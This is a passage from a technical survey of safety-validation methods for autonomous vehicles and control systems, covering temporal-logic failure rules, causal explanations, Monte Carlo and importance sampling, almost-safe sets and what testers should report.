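Surfaces and boxes suit failures that depend on a few starting values. Other failures depend on what happens during the run, such as when another driver brakes. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* describes these failures with formulas in signal temporal logic.

The method starts with 1,000 random formulas, each describing how the other road users or the sensor errors behave. It simulates runs that fit each formula and scores the formula higher if the runs end in likely failures. Genetic programming then recombines and mutates the best formulas for 30 generations.

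One experiment has an automated car turning left in front of an oncoming car.

| What the automated car normally does | Learned rule for the oncoming car | Share of runs fitting the rule that crash |
|---|---|---|
| Turns first | It accelerates hard for the first 0.36 s | 96.8% |
| Waits | It switches on its turn signal at the start, but drives straight on | 99.4% |
| Waits for a faster car further away | It signals or brakes hard in the first 0.36 s | 16.4% |

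The second rule gives an engineer a specific problem to fix, because it shows that the automated car relies too much on the turn signal. The third rule is just as easy to read, but more than 80% of the runs that fit it are safe.

These percentages measure precision. The paper leaves coverage to future work, so recall is unknown. The scoring rewards likely failures, and a formula that perfectly describes one common type of crash can score well even if it covers none of the others.

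A second experiment, with a pedestrian at a crossing, is an extreme case of this. The learned rule has the pedestrian accelerate at exactly 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other throughout the run. Every run that fits the rule ends in a crash, but the chance of a pedestrian moving exactly this way is zero. The rule works well for replaying a crash but describes the failure region poorly. A range of accelerations would be more useful, even if some runs in that range were safe.

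Requirement mining uses a similar idea to describe the safe side of the boundary. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem that engineers' written requirements are often vague or missing. The engineer gives the paper's algorithm a template, which is a temporal logic formula with some numbers left blank. For the braking car, the template might be "a car that starts at least 30 m away, at no more than θ m/s, never touches the obstacle".

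To find θ, a tester could pick the highest value that fits the runs so far, search for a crash that contradicts it, lower θ and repeat. For half brakes, θ would settle near 15.3 m/s. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) requires the completed formula to hold from every allowed starting condition. Failing to find more crashes is evidence that the formula does, but not proof.

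A mined formula describes what the system does, which may not be what it should do. If the brakes were faulty during the runs, the formula will fit the faulty behavior, and a car with half its braking power will satisfy it. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* calls such formulas de facto specifications, which an engineer then has to refine. An engineer who expected a limit of 21.7 m/s, the value for full brakes, would notice that something was wrong.

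### Explaining a failure by its cause

The rules on the test grid use only speed and distance, although every car on it has damaged brakes. Repairing the brakes would prevent 18 of the 34 crashes, but the rules don't show this. To find out what to repair, the tester has to inspect the system or rerun the scenario, changing one thing at a time.

*Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) presents CPSDebug, a tool that uses internal signals to explain failures in models built in Simulink, a widely used program for designing control systems. CPSDebug records these signals during tests and learns properties that hold in every passing run, such as "this mode is always 2 or 3". It then checks a failing run against those properties, groups the violations by when they first occur and marks the parts of the model they came from.

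In an aircraft control model, two position sensors on the same side fail two seconds apart. The aircraft can tolerate the first failure, so an engineer who watched only its movements would see nothing wrong until the second. CPSDebug showed violations at the time of each failure.

| Model | Injected fault | Signals in the model | Suspicious signals | Exact origin found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two position sensors fail | 426 | 17 | Yes |
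| Aircraft | Two hydraulic circuits lose pressure | 426 | 44 | Yes |
| Automatic transmission | Wrong value in an engine table | 51 | 4 | Yes |
| Automatic transmission | Wrong condition for changing state | 51 | 1 | No |

CPSDebug missed the last fault because that fault changed only the timing of the transmission's states, and the learned properties cover which values occur but not when. It did point to the state machine containing the fault, which narrows the search considerably.

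Four deliberately inserted faults are too few to establish how often the tool works. Three engineers from industry reviewed some of its output. One found it potentially very useful. The other two found it somewhat useful but couldn't clearly follow which event had caused which. The learned properties depend on the passing runs. If the braking car never exceeded 10 m/s in those runs, the tool could learn "speed is at most 10" and treat any higher speed as suspicious.

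Testers who can't see inside the system can change the scenario instead. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of things that reproduces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal stops the system from failing in the same way.

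In the paper's example, a simulated car hits obstacle 6 on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, but removing only 3 leaves the second group in place. An engineer who had found only the first group might move obstacle 3 and wrongly expect that to prevent the crash.

Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since 15 obstacles can form 32,768 groups. Yaacov and colleagues first remove random groups in 50 simulations to estimate which obstacles matter most. They then remove obstacles in that order until the crash goes away, and put back any that turn out not to matter. On 15 types of track with 15 to 19 obstacles, this method always needed fewer simulations than trying all the small groups first, with reductions ranging from about 5% to 78%.

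They also used the explanations to find a similar scenario that avoids the failure, by moving only the obstacles that matter. With 400 simulations per crash, this method usually needed smaller changes than random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. On the short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42, compared with 1.03 for random search and 0.67 for DeCaF. These averages include only crashes for which all three methods succeeded.

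The words "in the same way" matter because the study counts a crash into a different obstacle as a different failure. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 could therefore satisfy the definition even if the car then hit obstacle 2. A tester who wants a safe scenario needs to check for any crash.

An explanation for one crash may also not apply to another. If the car starts braking at 15 m/s with 20 m to stop, it crashes with half brakes but not with full ones, so the weak brakes are a necessary explanation. At 20 m/s, it needs 25.5 m to stop even with full brakes, so repairing them wouldn't prevent the crash. Before attributing a whole failure region to one cause, the tester should check whether the same change prevents crashes in different parts of the region.

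### How a biased search distorts the region

Suppose the search has found crashes only at 18 and 20 m/s, because its score steered it towards high speeds, and the tester summarizes them as "speed at least 18". This description covers every crash found, and its precision on the full grid is 90%. But its recall is only 53%, because it misses all 16 crashes at lower speeds.

A biased list can also make precision look too high. If a search produces 90 crashes and 10 safe runs, a description that flags every scenario has a precision of 90% on those runs. On the grid, where 34 of the 100 scenarios crash, its precision is 34%.

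Sampling unevenly is a sensible way to find the boundary of the failure region. Wang and colleagues and Pedrielli and colleagues both concentrate their runs where they expect to learn the most. But it is a mistake to use the same runs to measure how good the description is.

Even an unbiased grid can be misleading if the tester chose the rules to fit it. Moving each threshold in the first table's pair of rules halfway to the next grid value changes the minimum speeds to 15 and 9 m/s and the maximum distances to 42.5 and 17.5 m. The new rules flag the same 33 grid scenarios as the old ones. The table shows the results for fresh scenarios, drawn evenly from all speeds up to 20 m/s and all distances up to 50 m.

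| Rules | Precision on the grid | Recall on the grid | Precision on fresh scenarios | Recall on fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 91% | 88% | 97% | 71% |
| Thresholds moved halfway | 91% | 88% | 89% | 84% |

The original rules miss many crashes that fall between grid points, such as one at 15 m/s from 20 m.

### Testing both sides of the boundary

As with a surrogate model, rerunning only the predicted failures can't reveal the failures that the prediction missed, so the tester needs new scenarios from both sides of the boundary.

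With the original rules, 100 fresh scenarios from inside would include about 97 crashes, and 100 from outside would include about 13. The area outside is three times as large as the area inside, so each crash found there represents three times as many scenarios. Counting the 13 crashes three times gives a recall of 97 out of 136, or 71%. Counting them only once would overstate it as 97 out of 110, or 88%.

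This weighting matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose a description flags 1% of scenarios and every one of them fails. If 1% of the remaining scenarios also fail, the description misses about half of all failures. A tester who sampled 100 unflagged scenarios would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand unflagged scenarios fail, a rate that would put recall above 90%.

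## Comparing the result with purely data-driven testing

Testers who have used a formula or an expert's judgment to describe a failure region can check that description with data-driven methods, which use neither. These methods run the system from sampled starting conditions and draw conclusions from the results. They can estimate the failure rate, collect typical failures or map a set of states in which the system almost always stays safe.

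### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, draws scenarios at random from a stated distribution and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Its accuracy depends on how many failures it finds. With 100 failures, the typical error is about 10% of the estimate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that if the failure probability is about 10⁻ʳ, an error of 10% requires 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a failure rate of one in a million, that means 100 million runs, or nearly 700 years of computing at AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per simulation.

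The number of runs Monte Carlo testing needs doesn't depend on how many variables the scenario has, which makes it attractive for complicated systems. But it can easily find no failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its estimate of the position of a car cutting in front of it. In 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the car. This shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate in these tests is below about 0.15%, but it doesn't show how the truck fails.

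### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failed run then gets a weight:

w = probability of the run in normal operation / probability of the run under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights, divided by the total number of runs.

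Suppose one car in 10,000 has half its braking power and the rest have full power. Each approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s from a random distance between 20 and 100 m. The healthy cars need 14.3 m to stop, so they never crash. The damaged ones need 28.7 m, so 10.8% of them crash, and the overall failure rate is 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating this rate to within 10% by Monte Carlo would take about nine million runs.

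If the tester gives half of the simulated cars damaged brakes, each of their crashes gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs about 54 cars crash, so the estimate is 54 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of about 13%.

This works because the tester knew that damaged brakes cause crashes. Suppose healthy cars also crash in one of every 50,000 approaches because their radar misses the obstacle. The true failure rate would then be about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The method would still be correct on average, but hardly any single estimate would be close, because the 500 healthy runs have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. If they don't include one, the estimate leaves out about two-thirds of the failures. If they do, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 65 times the true rate.

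*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that the estimate can collapse even when the proposal produces many more failures than before.

Designing a good proposal is hardest when disturbances act throughout the run. In one simulation of an F-16 fighter, six disturbances over 200 time steps make 1,200 numbers to choose. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to propose the disturbance for one step at a time, based on the current state. Their method, SPAIS, repeats three steps:

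1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current network.
2. Update a stored set of runs, replacing old ones with new ones in a way that favours likely failures. Near misses count a little, because at first there may be no failures to learn from.
3. Retrain the network on the stored set.

It estimates the failure rate from the weighted results of all the simulations. Delecki and colleagues tried it on four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, with ten attempts of 50,000 runs each. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true rate.

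| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crossing | Aircraft avoiding another | F-16 avoiding the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

Monte Carlo does badly because 50,000 runs contain only one to three failures on average. The cross-entropy method ignores the current state when it chooses disturbances, and it suffers from under-coverage. A pendulum can fall to the left or right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, so a tester who repeated it ten times would have been falsely reassured by how closely the results agreed.

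SPAIS is clearly better here, although its 6% error on the pendulum is too small to interpret. The "true" rate is itself an estimate from ten million Monte Carlo runs with about 196 failures, so it has a typical error of about 7%.

Another approach, subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. If 10% of runs come within 10 m of the obstacle, 10% of those come within 5 m, and 10% of those end in a crash, the failure rate is 0.1%, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several ways.

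### Collecting typical failures

Engineers often want a varied collection of plausible failures more than they want a rate. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, start with a probability distribution for the conditions y that the designer can't control, such as the wind, and a cost J that measures how badly a run goes. They then sample conditions with probability proportional to

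(probability of y) × e^J

Their method samples failures using a random walk through the possible conditions. The walk tends to accept steps towards conditions that are more likely or lead to worse outcomes, but it sometimes accepts others, so it can move from one kind of failure to another. The method then adjusts the design to handle the failures it has collected, samples new failures of the improved design, and repeats.

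Dawson and Fan checked the predicted failures against 100,000 random tests. For a swarm of drones and for a power grid, two optimization methods appeared to have repaired every failure they predicted, but the random tests still contained many bad outcomes. The sampled failures accurately represented the worst cases.

However, the samples don't measure how often failures happen. The e^J term makes a condition as likely to appear as one that is about 22,000 times more probable but has a cost 10 lower, so the mix of sampled conditions depends on the units of the cost. The faster version also calculates gradients through the simulator. Dawson and Fan describe this setting as less general than black-box testing, so that version is arguably a gray-box method.

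*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduces DiFS, which instead trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. DiFS generates disturbances, keeps those that bring the system closest to failure, retrains the model on them and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate collisions from any starting situation at an intersection.

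Warner and colleagues tested the truck with both DiFS and adaptive stress testing. They trained each method on 1,000 simulations and evaluated it on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of these, and DiFS in nine, or about 3%. But the collisions from adaptive stress testing followed much the same pattern, while those from DiFS were more varied and required much less extreme errors. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid it. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

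As with any guided search, neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. Warner and colleagues also chose the size of the position errors, as an upper limit on what a specification would allow. They argue that a real sensor within this limit should be at least as safe. That may not be true if the sensor's errors persist, because the error model draws a new error at every time step. A sensor that is 1 m off in the same direction for three seconds could mislead the planner more than larger errors that average out.

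### The almost-safe set

The method that Weng and colleagues propose looks for the largest set of states that the system almost never leaves. As a tester would apply it to the braking car, it works like this:

1. Cover every state that isn't already a crash with boxes. The tester chooses the half-width δ of the boxes for each variable, for example 0.5 m for distance and 0.2 m/s for speed.
2. Pick the centre of a random box in the set and run the system from there.
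3. If the run ends in a crash, remove the starting box, together with the boxes that earlier runs have linked to it. This is called pruning.
4. If the run enters a state that is outside the set but not known to be unsafe, add a box there and record the link. This is called exploration.
5. Stop once a required number of runs have left the set unchanged.
6. Make the boxes smaller and the requirements stricter, and start again from the current set.

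To save runs, the method can test only the boxes near the edge of the set. The state can change by only a limited amount in one time step, so the system can't leave the set without passing through one of these boxes.

The required number of runs in step 5 is

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Here, ε is the largest acceptable share of bad starting boxes and 1 − β is the confidence. If the share of bad boxes were above ε, a random start would miss them with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent starts would all miss them with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The formula makes N large enough that (1 − ε)ᴺ is at most β. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, it gives 2,302 runs.

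Weng and colleagues define a bad box as one from whose centre the system can leave the set in a single time step. The guarantee is therefore that, with 90% confidence, at most 0.1% of the box centres are bad. It depends on several conditions:

- The tester draws the starting states independently.
- The tester controls all the other road users that the scenario specifies, and can observe every state that matters.
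- The system under test doesn't change during the tests.
- The boxes are small enough for their centres to represent them. The runs start only from the centres, so a dangerous state between two centres can go unnoticed.

The guarantee is weaker than "the system stays safe indefinitely with high probability", which is how Weng and colleagues describe their goal. If every step carried a 0.1% chance of leaving the set, a system would have a 9.5% chance of leaving within 100 steps. The real figure could be lower or higher, because a moving system doesn't visit all boxes equally often. A small share of bad boxes can cause many accidents if the system tends to drift into them.

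Testing until the system passes is also a problem, because the formula applies to a set that the tester fixes before the runs, while the algorithm keeps changing the set and counting again. Suppose 0.1% of the starts in a set are bad. A batch of 2,302 runs has a 10% chance of including none of them, and a tester who starts a new batch after every failure has a 65% chance of getting a batch without failures within ten attempts. Pruning improves the set between batches, so the algorithm should do better, but the confidence may still be below 90%. A tester can fix this by freezing the finished set and running a new batch on it.

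### The two-robot experiment

Weng and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that try not to collide. Six variables describe the situation: the distance between the robots in two directions, up to 10 m each way, and both robots' velocities, up to 1 m/s in each direction. Each robot's controller limits its acceleration using a formula that is supposed to keep the pair inside a calculated safe set.

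The tests showed that the calculated set was too large in some situations. The theory assumes that the controller acts continuously, but in practice it acts only every 0.1 seconds, so robots heading towards each other needed extra room. A gray-box tester who relied on the formula would have missed this kind of modelling error.

If all starting states are equally likely, the almost-safe set also gives a collision rate, which is the share of non-collision states outside the set. Weng and colleagues estimated this rate at 0.01078, using about 5,250 runs on average. Monte Carlo gave 0.01089 with 50,000 runs, and they conclude that Monte Carlo takes nearly ten times as many runs.

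The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the tenfold saving. The figure of 0.01078 comes from the average size of the sets found in repeated attempts, apparently 20, which would make about 105,000 runs in total. It therefore doesn't show how accurate a single attempt is. Monte Carlo would also have given a usable answer with fewer runs, with a typical error of about 13% for 5,250 runs.

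Weng and colleagues had the other robot either head for its own random target or try to intercept the robot under test. With a loose ε, the two policies gave different sets, but at ε = 0.001 the sets were about the same size, and the intercepting robot needed fewer runs. In theory, the results eventually agree as long as both policies allow the same dangerous actions. This is an advantage over counting failures, since an aggressive opponent would raise the failure rate.

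The method needs much more computation as the number of variables increases. A grid with the final box size needs about 250,000 boxes to cover the two-robot space. A third robot adds four variables and multiplies that number by 10,000. The number of clean runs needed at the end would stay at 2,302, but finding the set would take far more runs.

### Gray-box and data-driven testing side by side

Weng and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo and importance sampling, but not with backtracking, temporal logic or any other gray-box method. Delecki and colleagues also compared only black-box methods, as did Warner and colleagues. The table is therefore based on separate experiments and on how the methods work, not on a direct comparison.

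| | Gray-box testing | Data-driven testing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | Few if the knowledge is right | Thousands for a bound of 0.1%, and many more to measure a very low failure rate |
| Rare failures | Can include a fault of any stated probability | Monte Carlo misses them; importance sampling finds the kinds its proposal covers |
| Errors by experts or in models | Can hide failures without any warning | Affect which scenarios the tester tries, but not the outcome of a run |
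| Readability | A formula, rule or path that engineers can discuss | A number, a list of failures or a large table of boxes |
| Retesting after an update | Keep the hazards and requirements; recheck the models | Repeat the runs |
| More variables | Cell maps grow exponentially; formulas may not | No effect on Monte Carlo; the almost-safe set grows exponentially |

A fair comparison would give both kinds of method the same system and the same budget, including experts' time, and test their predictions on new scenarios. The result would probably depend on the system. For the braking car, three recorded stops and a formula describe the failure region better than thousands of random runs. But if the obstacle detector switches off at low speed, testers will soon find the fault with random runs and never find it with the formula.

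Driving software changes often, so retesting deserves more attention than it usually gets. The almost-safe guarantee applies only to an unchanging system, so in principle every update requires another 2,302 clean runs. Searches that use reinforcement learning also have to learn again after each change, which Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, consider inefficient for development and approval. A gray-box tester may need fewer new tests. If an update affects only the brakes, a few new stops are enough to measure b again. But the tester must know what the update affects, and a change in one part of the software can easily affect other parts.

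Replaying old failures is useful after an update, but it isn't enough. Weng and colleagues warn that a fixed list of scenarios becomes "hackable" as systems advance, since developers can make a system pass those scenarios without making it safer.

### The knowledge that data-driven testing still needs

Data-driven testers don't have to know how the system works, but someone still has to decide what to test. In the two-robot study, Weng and colleagues chose the six variables, the size of the boxes, the ten-second limit on each run, the other robot's behaviour and the distance that counts as a collision. Delecki and colleagues note that testers typically base the probabilities of disturbances on real-world data or expert knowledge. Dawson and Fan list the need for a known distribution as a limitation.

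These choices can change the result as much as a change to the system would. The two robots start up to 10 m apart in each direction. If Weng and colleagues had allowed 20 m, the number of possible positions would have quadrupled. At these low speeds, the extra positions are all safe, so the collision rate would have dropped from about 1.1% to 0.27% with the same robots.

Leaving out a variable is as serious in data-driven testing as it is in an expert's hazard list, but data-driven methods need fewer kinds of knowledge. Both approaches depend on the tester's choice of scenarios, and a gray-box search also depends on what the tester believes about how the system works.

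### What tests can refute and what they can verify

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* distinguishes prohibitions from obligations. A system violates a prohibition only by doing something that is banned, and it violates an obligation if it is incapable of a required behaviour.

| | Prohibition: the car never touches the obstacle | Obligation: the car is able to stop within 30 m from 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
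| Can tests refute it? | Yes, with one crash | No, because the car might manage it next time |
| Can tests verify it? | No, however many clean runs there are | Yes, with one such stop |

The paper proves that even infinitely many tests can't show that a system obeys a prohibition, because the system may respond differently when the tester repeats the same input. This is a stronger result than the usual explanation, which is that there are too many inputs to try.

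Some requirements combine both types, such as "The software gives exactly one answer to each question." A test can show that the software gives two different answers, but it can't prove that the software will never answer. No test of any system can refute certain other requirements, such as the privacy rule that every output must be possible from at least two different inputs, so that nobody can work out the input. Even if a tester has seen only one input that leads to an output, an untried input may lead to it too.

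The paper then extends the theory to gray-box testing by adding assumptions, which rule out some of the systems that could have produced the observed results. If the tester knows that the car always does the same thing in the same situation, one failure to stop within 30 m refutes the obligation in the table, because repeating the test would give the same result. The stopping formula with a constant b is another such assumption.

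The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, which tests often can't verify. For example, the assumption that the car never behaves in two different ways is itself a prohibition. The paper therefore recommends justifying such an assumption by other means, such as analyzing the source code, or stating it along with the test results.

The theory doesn't cover statistical guarantees, but it clarifies what they offer. The 2,302 clean runs support the claim that at most 0.1% of starting boxes are bad, which is weaker than verifying that the robots never collide. This claim also rests on assumptions, such as that the system doesn't change.

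### Using knowledge to choose the runs and data to judge them

The two families can work together. Testers can use a model or expert judgment to predict where failures are likely, then measure how common they are with weighted runs of the real system or a detailed simulator. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), for example, uses a surrogate model to approximate the failure region and build the proposal distribution, but runs the full model to get the estimate. If the surrogate is wrong, the estimate becomes noisier but still comes from runs of the full model.

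Dietrich and colleagues apply the idea to sets that a simplified model says are safe. They first fit a Gaussian process to find where in the set the failures are concentrated. They then draw a share α of their runs from that region and the rest from the whole set. This keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α), which lets them calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β:

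m + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here, m is the importance sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results, with safe runs counted as zero. In their test of a car braking behind another, this limit approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary binomial limit did.

The last term accounts for failures the tester doesn't know about. In the example with damaged brakes, 1,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. With W = 2 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is about 1.4%, more than a thousand times the estimate. 1,000 Monte Carlo runs without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.23%. Knowing about the brakes lets the tester measure brake-related crashes with very few runs, but it doesn't help rule out the radar failure.

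Awasthi and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, which fits a Gaussian process to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. They tested software that plans a car's path around slower traffic on a two-lane highway. The software failed either by leaving the road or by finding no path. As a baseline, they ran a grid of 1,331 combinations of the two cars' speeds and the initial gap, and found one cluster of 52 failures and another of 56.

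Bayesian optimization usually needed fewer than 100 runs to find both types of failure. A greedy rule for choosing the next run, which stays close to the worst result so far, missed one type in five of its ten attempts when it scored runs by how far the car strayed sideways. A rule that explored more found both types every time. With six variables and a grid of 19,800 combinations, one attempt needed 472 runs, and alternating between a score for each type of failure made the search more reliable.

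Awasthi and colleagues present this as a reduction of one to two orders of magnitude, but the comparison is with running the whole grid. Each failure type makes up about 4% of the smaller grid, so picking combinations at random would find both types after about 37 runs on average. On the larger grid it would take about 28 runs, fewer than the 30 the optimization uses to get started. The study therefore doesn't show that the optimization is better than random testing at finding these failures.

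The optimization also stopped once it had found a failure in each cluster that the grid had revealed. A tester with a new system doesn't know the clusters in advance, so has to decide when to stop in some other way.

### What the tester should report

People who evaluate a safety test, such as regulators and auditors, usually see its results but not the decisions behind them. They need enough detail to repeat some of the runs and to work out what would change the conclusion.

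| What to report | What a judge can check |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the system, and any changes during testing | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
| The failure set and the requirement, as formulas and in plain language | Whether a run that counts as a pass is really safe |
| The variables, their ranges and the distribution of scenarios, with the source of each | Whether easy scenarios have diluted the failure rate |
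| The box size, time step and length of the runs | Whether failures could fall between the boxes or happen after a run ends |
| What the tester assumed about the system, and the evidence for it | Which conclusions would no longer hold if an assumption were wrong |
| All runs, including training, tuning and abandoned batches | Whether a clean batch was the first attempt or the tenth |
| The number of failures, and the estimate with its confidence limits | Whether the number of runs supports the claim |
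| For importance sampling, the proposal and the largest weights | Whether one or two runs determine the whole estimate |
| The inputs and random seeds of the failures and of some passes | Whether the runs give the same result when repeated |

Reporting all the runs matters even when a method looks efficient. Warner and colleagues list their 1,000 training simulations separately from the 300 evaluation runs, so a reader can see that each search took 1,300 in total. Weng and colleagues say that their run counts for importance sampling leave out the data used to set it up.

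Anyone judging a result from importance sampling should look at the weights before the estimate. In the radar example, a single crash with a weight of 2 would account for more than 99% of the total. The reported failure rate would then depend almost entirely on one run, so the tester should do more runs of that kind before anyone relies on the rate.
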